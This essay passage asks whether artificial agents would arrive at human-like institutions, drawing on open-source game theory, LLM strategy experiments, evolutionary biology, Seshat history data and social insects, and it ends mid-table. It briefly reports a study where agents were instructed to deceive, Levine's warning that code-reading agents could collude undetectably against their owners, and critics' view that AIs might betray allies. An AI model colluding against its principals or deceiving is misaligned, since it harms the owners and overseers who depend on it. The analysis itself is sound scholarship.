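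Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that work only by simulation cannot make all three pirates cooperate for certain, given a mild condition about when programs stop. Exactly which payoffs such programs can reach remains an open question. A public source of random numbers is a very simple institution, yet it lets agents sustain outcomes that they otherwise could not.

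### Language models that write the programs

People have tried to build programs like these for years, with mixed results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three did not use it and played randomly. Language models are much better at reading code than the hand-written programs of that time.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can predict how a program will behave. They asked the models whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It still got 84% right when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

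They then had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code during a ten-round game. After each game, both agents saw the result and each other's program, then wrote new programs. Each pairing played ten runs of ten games. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

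The programs relied on their opponents' code most in the first game and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, because the agents found that variants of tit for tat did nearly as well as anything more elaborate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to model a population in which successful types spread. The population could settle on either honest or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

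These experiments show that language models can write and respond to strategic code. They are weaker evidence about whether code alone can produce cooperation, because ten rounds are enough for ordinary reciprocity, and the models' training data probably included a lot about tit for tat.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used a more systematic method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites one player's program as the best response it can find to the other's, guided by scores and by tests of whether the code runs. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging game. However, those tasks mostly reward agents for working together, so they require less trust than the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

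In both studies, the agents could read each other's short programs but not the models that wrote them. Even partial knowledge may matter. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that equilibria in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments could sustain more cooperation when programs had more information about each other.

### Which equilibrium arises

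A folk theorem describes which outcomes agents could sustain, but not which one they will reach. Suppose A submits the exact-match program that gives A 3.5 points and B 2.25, while B submits one that gives B the larger share. The texts differ, so both defect and get 1. This is the lowest combined payoff in the kite, even though every point in it is available to them. Mutual defection is also stable, because when both programs always defect, neither agent gains by replacing its own.

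Critch and colleagues point out that ordinary Nash equilibria have this problem too. The fact that two players have no reason to depart from an agreement doesn't explain why either should expect the other to follow it. They need some discussion, mediator or shared theory to align their expectations. If that process reveals enough about each player, the players could use that information to make conditional commitments and do better than in the original equilibrium.

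Glass shows how history can determine the outcome. In this game, one agent receives 60 units, reads another agent's strategy in plain English, and then either splits the units equally with that agent or keeps them all. Glass ran a tournament of nine strategies, used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to decide how each would treat the others, and modelled a population in which higher-earning strategies became more common.

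When selection was strong, the population settled into one of two states. In 80% of 2,000 random starting mixes, the surviving strategies included one that refuses to share with unconditional givers because they also feed exploiters. In the other 20%, the survivors included a strategy that protects unconditional givers by treating each agent as that agent would treat an unconditional giver. Unconditional givers almost disappeared in the first state and made up about 17% of the population in the second.

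Yet nearly everyone left in either state shares with everyone else, so the payoffs are almost the same. The two societies would therefore count as one institution if compared by their payoffs, but as two if compared by their rules. The 80% and 20% depend on which strategies Glass included, so they are not estimates of how often either society would arise elsewhere.

Owners may be able to reduce the damage without knowing which equilibrium their agents will reach. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to agents' options and incentives that leave no owner worse off, however the agents play. For example, two firms might expect their agents to end up in court sometimes. If both firms tell their agents to use a cheaper arbitrator instead, who rules as the court would, and the agents bargain as before, neither firm will be worse off.

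### How much transparency adds

If we count institutions by the payoffs they sustain, reading code greatly expands the possibilities for agents that meet only once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium payoffs grow from the single point (1, 1) to the whole kite. But reading code adds nothing for patient agents that meet repeatedly, because they could already reach every point inside the kite. Like patient people, transparent agents can't get more than is feasible and won't accept less than their floor.

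Counting institutions by their rules gives a much larger number. Infinitely many programs sustain each point in the kite, since even adding a comment to an exact-match program makes a new one. Hardly anyone would call programs that differ only in a comment different institutions. Whether a program matches texts, finds proofs or runs simulations matters more, because each method works with different partners and fails in different ways.

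Familiar institutions can also support the same outcomes in theory but produce different ones in practice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of supporting cooperation: repeated play, reputation, contracts, and a mediator who can move on the players' behalf. It proves that each can sustain any combination of moves that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. When six language models were tested in four games, they consistently defected without such help. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at getting them to cooperate, while repeated play did much worse when partners changed.

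### Treaties, escrow and bylaws

People can already make commitments that depend on what others do. Many treaties take effect only once enough states have ratified them, so no state is bound alone. In escrow, a third party holds each side's deposit until both have done their part. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma deposits 3 points, and a player who defects forfeits the deposit to the other. The deposit then deters defection just as a court's 3-point fine would, and both players cooperate in a single round without reading any code.

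A mediator can reproduce Tennenholtz's program even more closely. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both let it decide for them, and defect for a player if only that player does. The result is the same as with exact matching, and neither player has to understand the other's reasoning.

Critch and colleagues treat published bylaws as a rough human counterpart to source code. They imagine two companies, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. After inspecting each other, the companies sign an "affidavit" stating that both will cooperate. The statement comes true because both companies believe it, even though it isn't a contract and adds no penalty. This is still a conjecture about human organisations. Bylaws leave much to directors' judgement, and directors can change their minds after an inspection, whereas a program that has stopped changing will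 do what its code specifies.

Programs have a similar weakness, however, because an operator could show one program and run another. In Tennenholtz's model, the players trust the computer to run the code they submitted, which gives it much the same job as an escrow holder. On this comparison, transparent agents have a cheaper version of a familiar institution. The saving could still matter, because an escrow service is worth hiring for a $100 audit but not for a ten-cent job.

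The human alternatives are weakest where no respectable third party would help. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so cartel members have to worry that others will secretly undercut them. Agents that could read each other's code could enforce such an agreement without a court. Levine warns that such agents might collude against the people they work for in ways that humans could neither match nor detect.

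## Accident and repetition in evolution and human history

Proving that agents could sustain an institution does not show that they would ever arrive at it. The obvious test would be to start the same society many times and see which institutions develop. Nobody can do this with human history, but biologists have long argued about the same question for living things and have run some of the equivalent experiments.

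### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to some early moment, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. He was most interested in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when most of today's main animal body plans appeared alongside many strange ones that died out.

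1. Early animals had many body plans, and only a few survived.
2. The survivors were no better adapted than the rest, so survival was close to a lottery.
3. Later animals could evolve only by modifying the bodies that the survivors passed on.
4. A rerun would therefore produce very different animals, and almost certainly nothing like humans.

Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, similarly wrote in 1985 that a rerun of evolution might have given us wiwaxiids, an extinct group, instead of molluscs (quoted in Beatty 2006, *Replaying Life's Tape*). But Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues for the opposite conclusion.

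1. Separate lineages keep evolving similar solutions, in everything from molecules to social systems.
2. They do so because few solutions work.
3. Major steps, such as the first nervous systems, reused parts that already existed for other purposes, so they did not need an extraordinary accident.
4. A rerun would therefore produce much the same kinds of living thing, including something very like a human.

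His examples include bacteria that build many-sided protein compartments that look like the coats of viruses, although the two evolved separately. Another is a single-celled parasite of worms that has come to resemble a tapeworm, with attachment structures and segments that break off.

Plenty of evidence shows that evolutionary solutions recur. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, cites a count of at least 49 animal lineages that separately evolved organs for detecting light. It is harder to show that only a few solutions work. Orgogozo points out that biologists tend to choose a case of convergence first and then look for its environmental cause. Most places also have many different species, which suggests that one environment allows many solutions.

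Gould's lottery idea is also hard to test. Biologists have since reclassified many of his strange animals as early relatives of living groups, so there may have been fewer distinct body plans than he thought. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that this would not support Gould's opponents, because if only a few body plans ever arose, the survivors can't have outcompeted many alternatives.

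### Two meanings of contingency

Beatty distinguishes two things Gould meant when he said that evolution was contingent. One is that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, because chance events intervene. The other is that different starting points lead to different outcomes, even in the same environment.

A marble in a bowl is contingent in neither sense, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and its final position carries no trace of where it came from. Whales do carry a trace of their origins. Like fish, they have no legs, but they still have the remnants of a pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.

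Conventions can be contingent in both senses, depending on chance and on the past. Chance may decide which side of the road the first drivers choose, and later drivers inherit that choice. The economic historian Paul David (1994), in *Why are institutions the 'carriers of history'?*, attributes part of this dependence on the past to expectations. Shared experience leads people to expect the same behaviour from each other. These expectations let them coordinate without anyone in charge, but also make the old arrangement hard to leave.

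Researchers could test for chance by giving identical groups of agents identical tasks and seeing whether they settle on the same rules. They could test for dependence on the past by starting the groups with different rules and seeing whether the differences disappear. Biologists have done both kinds of experiment with bacteria.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask of broth containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations or so, they freeze a sample, which they can later thaw and grow.

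The review *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that after more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations had become much fitter, with larger cells that grew faster. Beneficial mutations had often occurred in the same genes, but the exact mutations were rarely the same. Half of the populations had also evolved much higher mutation rates.

The broth contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate, and its flask turned cloudy with extra cells. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability.

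The ability to eat citrate might have needed only one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had happened to accumulate. Zachary Blount, then a student of Lenski's, tested these explanations by thawing cells from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If one rare mutation was enough, citrate eaters should have reappeared as readily from early samples as from late ones.

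In *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017), Blount reports testing more than 40 trillion cells over almost three years. The ability evolved again 17 times, always in populations he had started with cells from generation 20,000 or later. Something must have changed by then that made the ability more likely to evolve.

Later work identified much of the history that prepared the bacteria to eat citrate. Some of them leaked a waste product, acetate, and others evolved to live on it. Cells process acetate and citrate through the same chemical cycle, so adapting to acetate also prepared them for citrate. Without the last of these adaptations, access to citrate would have made the cells sick. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that timing mattered. Eating citrate would have been slightly useful at the beginning, but cells that were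 rapidly getting better at eating glucose would have outcompeted any cell that could do it. The new ability could spread only after that competition subsided.

An institution could have a similar history if it depends on an earlier one that people adopted for other reasons. In the simulation by Yamamoto and colleagues, for example, cooperation evolved only with the help of two reputation norms that later became rare.

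Conway Morris accepts that the citrate result was an accident but calls it "of only parochial relevance". The ability to eat citrate arose by a rare accident in one flask, but most other microbes have it, and some wild *E. coli* have gained it by picking up the necessary genes from other bacteria.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) also question the usual reading. Their laboratory had earlier produced bacteria that could grow on citrate much sooner, by selecting directly for that ability. Blount and colleagues stress that such selection has to be prolonged and intense. Still, how accidental an outcome is seems to depend partly on how strongly the environment rewards it.

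Another experiment tested whether a population's past affects its later evolution. Michael Travisano and colleagues took one strain from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, started three new populations from each, and fed all 36 on a different sugar, maltose. At first their fitness varied widely. After 1,000 generations it was nearly the same, so selection had erased most of the effect of their different histories.

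Selection does not always make populations converge. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and concluded that convergence weakens the longer populations have been apart and the more their environments have differed. To illustrate the effect of deeper differences, they give an example from nature. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a kind of lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

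If institutions follow the same pattern, agents very unlike humans should converge on human institutions less than other humans would. Today's language models are hard to classify here because they inherited a great deal from us by learning from human writing.

### When convergence is evidence of a law

Powell and Mariscal argue that biologists who cite convergence against Gould group together cases with very different causes. Their main example is the anole lizards of the Caribbean. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have a short-legged anole that lives on twigs and a long-legged one that lives on tree trunks and the ground. The biologist Jonathan Losos and colleagues found in 1998 that these types had mostly evolved separately on each island, which looks like evolution running four times with the same result.

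But the lizards on all four islands started with nearly the same body and developed in much the same way. The similar outcomes may therefore show only what selection does to anoles. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition", because Gould would have expected it. If the anole's body is an accident of history, everything that repeatedly follows from it depends on that accident too. They reserve "true convergence" for similarities that do not depend on such a shared accident.

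Three questions help to tell the two apart.

- **Specificity:** how precise is the shared trait? Having some kind of sense organ is so vague that even Gould would expect it in every rerun. An eye with a lens and a retina is a much more informative match.
- **Independence:** how much inherited machinery do the lineages share that helps produce the trait? Distant relatives usually share less, but this is only a rough guide, since some genes have lasted for hundreds of millions of years.
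- **Scope:** how common are the conditions that the trait requires? Red, trumpet-shaped flowers full of nectar have evolved nearly 20 times, but only where there are birds to drink it.

Image-forming eyes do well on all three. They have evolved in vertebrates, molluscs, jellyfish and their relatives, and even single-celled organisms, and light obeys the same laws everywhere. Many animals share a gene, Pax-6, that triggers the growth of eyes, but it does not determine the form of the lens or retina, so it doesn't explain why the eyes are alike. It is still unknown whether light-sensitive cells would evolve again.

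Most of the roughly 70 lineages with simple eyespots never evolved a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal do not count this against convergence, because Gould claimed that a trait would probably not appear at all if evolution were rerun. A few truly independent appearances in one history are evidence against his claim, even if most lineages never acquire the trait.

### Farming, states, writing and money

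Several major developments in human history happened more than once. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020) notes that farming and settled villages arose independently in about a dozen regions after the climate stabilised at the end of the last ice age. Historians usually count about six places where states arose without copying a neighbour: Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus valley, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. Writing probably began separately in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and perhaps also in Egypt. The separate origins of money are harder to count because so many things can serve as money. Lydia, in what is now Turkey, struck coins at about the time Chinese states were casting bronze money shaped like spades and knives, and the Aztecs later paid with cacao beans and cotton cloth.

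Some of these similarities are more specific than others. Almost any government with officials and a territory counts as a state, so having one is a vague similarity. Writing is more specific, but it recurs less reliably. The Inca governed millions of people in the Andes without writing in the usual sense and with little or no money. They kept accounts on knotted cords and collected taxes as labour. Some way of keeping records therefore seems more likely to recur than writing, and some way of collecting resources more likely than money.

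The American cases are about as culturally independent as human history allows, since people there had lived apart from Eurasia for well over 10,000 years before either region had a state. By Powell and Mariscal's standard, though, they resemble the lizards, because the builders of all six early states had the same kind of brain, the same capacity for language, similar family ties and similarly limited memories.

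As with Pax-6, the shared inheritance matters only if it helps explain the similarity, so a human similarity is not necessarily a Gouldian repetition. Knotted cords and clay tablets both make up for forgetting, so human memory probably helps explain them. Memory less obviously helps explain rules about who may use scarce water.

### One dimension of complexity

The largest attempt to measure such regularities uses Seshat, a database of past societies. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) chose 30 areas, three in each of ten world regions, and recorded who governed them at 100-year intervals from the beginnings of farming until 1900 at the latest. This gave 414 independent political units, or polities, ranging from single villages to empires.

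They collected 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, record-keeping, kinds of literature and money. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single score that captured the most variation across all nine. That score captured 77.2% of the variation, with all nine characteristics contributing about equally. They had expected to need two scores, one for scale and one for the rest.

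Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds across continents. For each region, they predicted each of the nine characteristics of its polities from the other eight, using relationships found in the rest of the world. On their measure of accuracy, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median was 0.91 for North America but 0.08 for Southeast Asia. They attributed the low values mostly to some regions having few polities and to small societies borrowing writing or money from larger ones.

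If we plot known societies on a chart with one axis for each of the nine characteristics, they lie fairly close to a single line, much as Raup's ammonoids filled only part of his chart of shells. This is evidence that large societies need several things together, which favours the narrow answer.

The result depends on which characteristics the chart includes. Earlier critics had objected that measures of social complexity focus too much on size and hierarchy. Most of the nine characteristics are measures of size or things that large governments tend to have. None describes how a society chooses its rulers, who owns land or how people inherit it, so a republic and a hereditary monarchy of the same size could get almost the same score. The finding that societies become larger and more elaborate in similar ways is therefore compatible with a great variety of institutions at any given size.

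Societies that borrow from one another or share ancestors also don't count as separate reruns. There are few independent checks on the result. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, six of which used Seshat. One of these, Miranda and Freeman's *The two types of society* (2020), sorted 271 past societies into two broad types with five subtypes between them. Miranda and Freeman warn that repeated studies with other methods and data are needed to know how robust such results are.

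### The case for human variety

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made the best-known recent case for variety in social institutions in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They reject the idea that societies develop in a fixed sequence from small, equal bands to large states with rulers. Some societies changed their institutions with the seasons. For the annual buffalo hunt, for example, several peoples of the North American Great Plains appointed a police force with the power to punish people, and disbanded it afterwards.

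Graeber and Wengrow also describe large settlements without obvious rulers. About 6,000 years ago, thousands of people in what is now Ukraine lived in towns built as large rings of houses. Archaeologists have found no palaces there. The Mexican city of Teotihuacan had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants. From about 300 CE, the city stopped building great pyramids and instead built solid, comfortable apartment compounds, which housed most of its people.

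In *The Dawn of Everything*, Graeber and Wengrow argue that what we call a state combines three kinds of power: control of violence, control of knowledge, and personal charisma. They argue that the three have separate origins and have often existed apart. If so, the modern state is one combination among several, and large societies don't have to develop into it.

The archaeological evidence is open to dispute, because rulers do not always leave palaces behind. The seasonal cases are better supported, since observers recorded them. A database with one entry per century would probably miss them, so they do not conflict with the Seshat result. They suggest that people with the same biology can run very different institutions, even within the same year.

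### Which histories are fragile

Whether a rerun of history would turn out differently also depends on the level of detail we compare. *How fragile was history?* (Lewis, 2018) suggests that a particular empire or world war could easily not have happened, but that the long sequence from hunting and gathering to farming and industry probably would have happened anyway. Gould made a similar distinction in biology. He accepted that physical laws limit the broad paths evolution can take, but insisted that accidents determine most of the details.

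The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues in *Contingency and History* (2016) that history becomes more fragile where there are institutions of command and control, and more robust where outcomes come from whole populations acting within fairly stable institutions. His explanation doesn't depend only on scale.

Suppose 1,000 households each decide independently whether to adopt a new crop, and each has a 60% chance of doing so. In any rerun of history, the chance that a majority won't adopt it is less than one in a billion. If a king with the same 60% chance decides for everyone, the households won't adopt the crop in 40% of reruns.

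On this view, human institutions help determine how much accidents matter. The calculation also holds only if the households decide independently. A thousand copies of one artificial agent with the same information and reasoning would be more like the king, so even a large society of copies could have a fragile history.

### Ants, bees and termites

Some insects, like humans, live in large, organised societies. Termites descend from cockroaches, while ants and bees descend from wasps, and these two lineages last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. Yet termites, ants and some bees all evolved to live in colonies where a few members reproduce and most of the others work.

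Some insects farm, as humans do. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food on beds of chewed leaves, remove harmful moulds, and carry bacteria whose antibiotics help control disease. A young queen takes a piece of the fungus to start a new garden. Certain termites and several groups of beetles evolved fungus farming independently. Together with the human cases, this makes farming one of the best candidates for true convergence among social arrangements. The practices resemble each other in fairly specific ways, the farmers share no inherited machinery for farming, and the main condition for farming to arise is only that tending food makes it more plentiful.

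Honeybees have something like an election. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and dance longer for better ones, which attracts other scouts to those sites. The swarm moves once enough scouts have gathered at one site. Some ants also choose nests by quorum. The scouts have little reason to exaggerate the merits of their own favourite, as people would be tempted to do, because they will all live in the same nest.

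Other arrangements have no close human counterpart. In honeypot ants, some workers hang from the nest ceiling and store liquid food in their swollen bodies for the rest of the colony. Honeybee workers have ovaries but rarely raise young of their own, and they eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton explained how such behaviour could evolve. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread if

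*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. A worker can therefore pass on her genes by raising her siblings instead of her own young.

In ants, bees and wasps, males have only one set of genes, so every daughter gets all of her father's. Full sisters share the whole paternal half of their genes and, on average, half of the maternal half. Their relatedness is therefore *r* = ½ + ¼ = ¾, compared with ½ between mother and daughter. But *r* is only ¼ between sister and brother, so the average for full siblings is ½. Termites have the usual two sets of genes in both sexes, and their full siblings also have an average *r* of ½. In both groups, if a queen has only one mate, helping her raise a sibling is worth as much genetically to a worker as raising an offspring, so even a small advantage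 to working together can make helping the better option.

Relatedness also explains why honeybees eat each other's eggs. An unmated worker can lay eggs that develop into males. The table gives a worker's relatedness to different males, assuming that each father has the same number of daughters in the colony.

| Male | Queen with one mate | Queen with ten mates |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own son | 0.5 | 0.5 |
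| The queen's son | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son | 0.375 | 0.15 |

Honeybee queens usually have ten or more mates, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. Each worker is most closely related to her own sons, so she gains by laying eggs. But she is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so she also gains by destroying other workers' eggs. Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. The biologist Francis Ratnieks predicted this pattern in 1988, and later comparisons across dozens of species found that such policing is more common where workers are less closely related.

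Biologists still dispute how much relatedness explains the evolution of colony life. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that high relatedness may be more a consequence of colony life than a cause, and well over 100 biologists signed a rebuttal. High relatedness alone is not enough to produce self-sacrifice. Many aphids reproduce by cloning, so a whole group can be genetically identical, but only a small minority of aphid species have soldiers that sacrifice themselves for the others.

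Natural selection aligned the interests of related ants, but copies of an artificial agent will help each other only if their training or instructions give them a common goal.

### When a constraint is lifted

Social insects have different bodies and family ties from ours, and they have built societies that no human group has, which supports the view that the space of possible institutions is large. But there is also evidence that the space is small, because insects developed farming and policing without human brains. Whether artificial agents would develop either one depends on why it arose.

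| What recurs | A possible cause | Does the cause remain for artificial agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | some resources grow when tended | yes, where agents need such resources |
| Record-keeping | people forget, die and disagree about the past | partly, since agents with perfect records may disagree about whose is right |
| Layers of officials | a person can deal with only a few others at once | less, if agents can exchange information much faster |
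| Policing | members can gain at the group's expense | yes, unless their aims are fully aligned |
| Sterile workers | helpers pass on genes through relatives | no, though copies with a common goal may also sacrifice themselves |

States in Mexico and Mesopotamia both developed layers of officials. If they did so because people can follow only a few conversations at a time, we can infer little from this similarity about agents without that limit. If they did so because someone had to settle conflicts between strangers, artificial agents may need officials too. We can't easily separate these explanations using the human record, since every large state has had both conflicts between strangers and people with limited attention.

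Insects provide a partial test. A leafcutter ant colony can have several million workers, each with a tiny brain, and nobody gives orders, not even the queen. So a very large group of limited agents can organise itself without officials, at least when the work is fairly simple and the workers' interests mostly agree. This makes conflict a more plausible reason for human hierarchy, although human work is also more varied than an ant's.

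A defender of the narrow answer can reply that artificial agents will often serve rival owners, which makes them more like strangers in a city than ants in a nest. But owners can also decide how much their agents' aims conflict. A thousand agents working for a thousand competing firms would probably need something like courts, while a thousand working for one firm might need as little government as ants do.

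## Whether competition leads back to familiar institutions

Agents with rival owners would compete for customers, computing power and money. Defenders of the narrow answer can argue that this competition alone would lead the agents back to familiar institutions, because agents that trade, keep promises and punish cheats do better than those that don't.

Two agents can gain from trade even when one is faster at every task. Suppose agent A can do an audit in one hour and a translation in two, while agent B needs four hours for either. Clients buy only translated audits, so each sale takes one audit and one translation. Working alone for 24 hours, A completes eight sales and B completes three, or eleven in total. If B does only translations, it finishes six, which leaves A time for twelve audits and six more translations. Together they make twelve sales. But A now depends on B to deliver, so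 both need some reason to keep their promises.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a fuller version of this argument in a December 2025 talk, in response to a worry that the blogger Scott Alexander described in his essay "Meditations on Moloch". The worry is that if AIs can multiply quickly, competition may become so harsh that any agent that cares about something other than growth loses out, and only identical growth-seekers remain. Millidge's answer is roughly as follows.

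1. Harsh competition does not leave one kind of winner. Plankton compete for light in much the same water, yet there are a great many species of them.
2. Many different AIs could therefore survive alongside each other.
3. A group whose members cooperate is stronger than individuals who fight each other, so competition favours cooperation.
4. A group lasts only if it can deal with cheats, so it develops rules, punishments and values such as honesty.
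5. Cooperation has evolved many times, so it does not depend on anything peculiar to humans.
6. A society of competing AIs would probably develop similar values, and might even invent something like liberalism or democracy.

The first two steps rely on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. Suppose each agent runs on one of two models, earning $10 a day on model X or $8 on model Y. Thieves study the more common model more closely, because a trick that works on one copy works on the rest, so each agent loses $10 a day multiplied by its model's share of the population.

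| Share of agents on model X | An agent on X keeps | An agent on Y keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1 | $7 |
| 60% | $4 | $4 |
| 30% | $7 | $1 |

Y spreads when X is very common, and X spreads when it is rare, so the population settles at 60% X and the better earner never takes over.

Millidge compares this to coalition politics. If three agents have strengths of 40, 30 and 30, the first can beat either of the others but not both together. The weaker two therefore have a reason to join forces.

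Frequency-dependent selection is only one possible explanation for the variety of plankton, so they are an ambiguous example of it. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who made the puzzle famous in 1961, suggested that conditions in the water change too often for any one species to displace the others. Frequency-dependent selection also supports the narrow answer less than it seems to. If cheats learn to exploit the most common reputation system, agents may do better under a rare one, and several systems could coexist.

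Millidge also mentions ways the argument might fail. One AI might become stronger than all the others combined. Monitoring might become so good that nobody could cheat, and agents would then have little use for norms of honesty. An AI that wants only paper clips and another that wants only staplers would have less to trade than two people, who each want many things. And agents with enough computing power might work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them, instead of following a general rule such as "never steal".

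### Replacing trade and friendship

In written replies to the talk, critics argued that AIs need not cooperate in the ways people do. Some pointed to copying and merging. In the example of the translated audits, trade raises total sales from eleven to twelve. But if B's owner replaces B with a copy of A, the total rises to 8 + 8 = 16. Trade between A and B was worthwhile only as long as B's computer had to run B. Some exchange might survive, since A's owner could charge a licence fee for the copy, but A and B would no longer trade with each other.

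Two AIs could replace a long relationship with a single bargain by merging. One critic imagined a powerful AI that wants paper clips and a weaker one that wants staples. If the weaker one has 1% of the bargaining power, they could merge into an AI that weights paper clips at 99% and staples at 1%. Both might prefer this to conflict. They would still have to negotiate the weights, and each would want to inspect the new AI before handing over its resources. After that, they would not need a court to settle disputes between them.

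Another objection was that AIs might cooperate for less durable reasons than people do. A strategic AI might abandon an ally as readily as a person switches to a more convenient calendar, and betray it once the alliance was no longer useful. Human friendship is more robust because people value their friends for their own sake. If AIs cooperate only out of calculation, they may need larger deposits and stricter enforcement than people do, because no loyalty would stop them from cheating when it benefits them.

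The same critic compared Millidge's reasoning with an old dispute about AI and art. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI motivated to compress its observations would do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the AI could do far better at compression by creating encrypted streams of zeros and then revealing the key. Science and art help with compression, but they are not the best way to achieve it. Friendship and democracy may likewise work better than no cooperation, but still not be what competition would finally select.

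Even if AIs developed social instincts, these might differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs are for walking, but an engineer who had seen only mice would not have predicted the crab's. A society of AIs with some way to deal with cheats would be weak evidence of convergence, and one with juries of twelve much stronger, by Powell and Mariscal's test of specificity.

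Critics also doubted that cooperation among machines would include humans. Companies have reputations and make agreements, and they could do the same in a society without people. Millidge largely agreed, but replied that cooperation may still be a common outcome even if it doesn't involve humans. So even if AIs developed courts and contracts, humans might have no standing in them, much as most animals have none in ours.

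### Four functions and sixteen institutions

A list of everything a society needs might narrow the possibilities further. In the 1950s, the sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that every viable social system has to perform four functions. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) uses these functions to derive sixteen institutions for a society of AI agents on the internet.

| Function | What it involves | Institutions for agents |
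|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | obtaining and using resources | investment, production, entrepreneurship, commitment to shared standards |
| Goal attainment | choosing common aims and pursuing them | administration, executive, legislature, constitution |
| Integration | coordinating members and managing conflict | forums for competing interests, citizenship and enforcement, courts, standards for membership |
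| Latency | preserving values and passing them on | education and certification, kinship, moral community, ultimate values |

The number sixteen comes from dividing each of the four functions into the same four. An economy, for example, needs resources, which investment provides, and a government needs resources from its administration. Dividing once more gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 items. Ruan used these as a checklist for OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, and the services around it, and estimated that together they covered at most 19% of the items. The totals depend on how many times one repeats the division, so sixteen is not a count of institutions that societies have been found to need.

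Kinship is a good test of how far an institution's function determines its form. Parsons treated the family as the main place where new members of a society learn its norms. In Ruan's version, an agent's owner acts as the parent. The owner trains the agent before releasing it, then puts up a deposit that the owner may lose if the agent misbehaves. But an operator could copy the settings of a well-behaved agent into every new one, which would pass on the norms without anything like a parent. And an operator who restored the same saved agent every morning would have no new members to teach.

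The sociologist Robert Merton objected in 1949 that different arrangements can serve the same function. If there were just two independent ways to fill each of the sixteen functions, there would be 2^16 = 65,536 possible societies. A list of functions therefore excludes societies that lack any of them, but does little to narrow down how the remaining societies work.

Ruan calls the list of sixteen institutions a heuristic, grants that other sociological theories would give different architectures, and describes the need for all sixteen as a design recommendation. That recommendation would lose support if agents with fewer than eight of the institutions kept cooperating and stayed aligned with human values. OpenClaw has attracted a very large number of agents despite its low score, but it is not yet such a case because it has also had serious security failures, which Ruan attributes to its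 missing institutions.

Conversely, agents can adopt a familiar institution, such as money, that does not do its usual job. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated town with wages, businesses and money. They gave 20 of the agents an extra 5,000 Nepalese rupees each. More than 300 time steps later, those agents were still hoarding 96.7% of it.

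### Learning programs that came to use money

Long before language models existed, economists tested whether artificial agents would adopt a familiar institution. In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) placed simple learning programs in Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright's model, where nobody can get what they want by a direct swap. The model has three goods, which we can call salt, grain and ice.

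| Agent | Makes | Wants | Cost of storing what it makes, per round |
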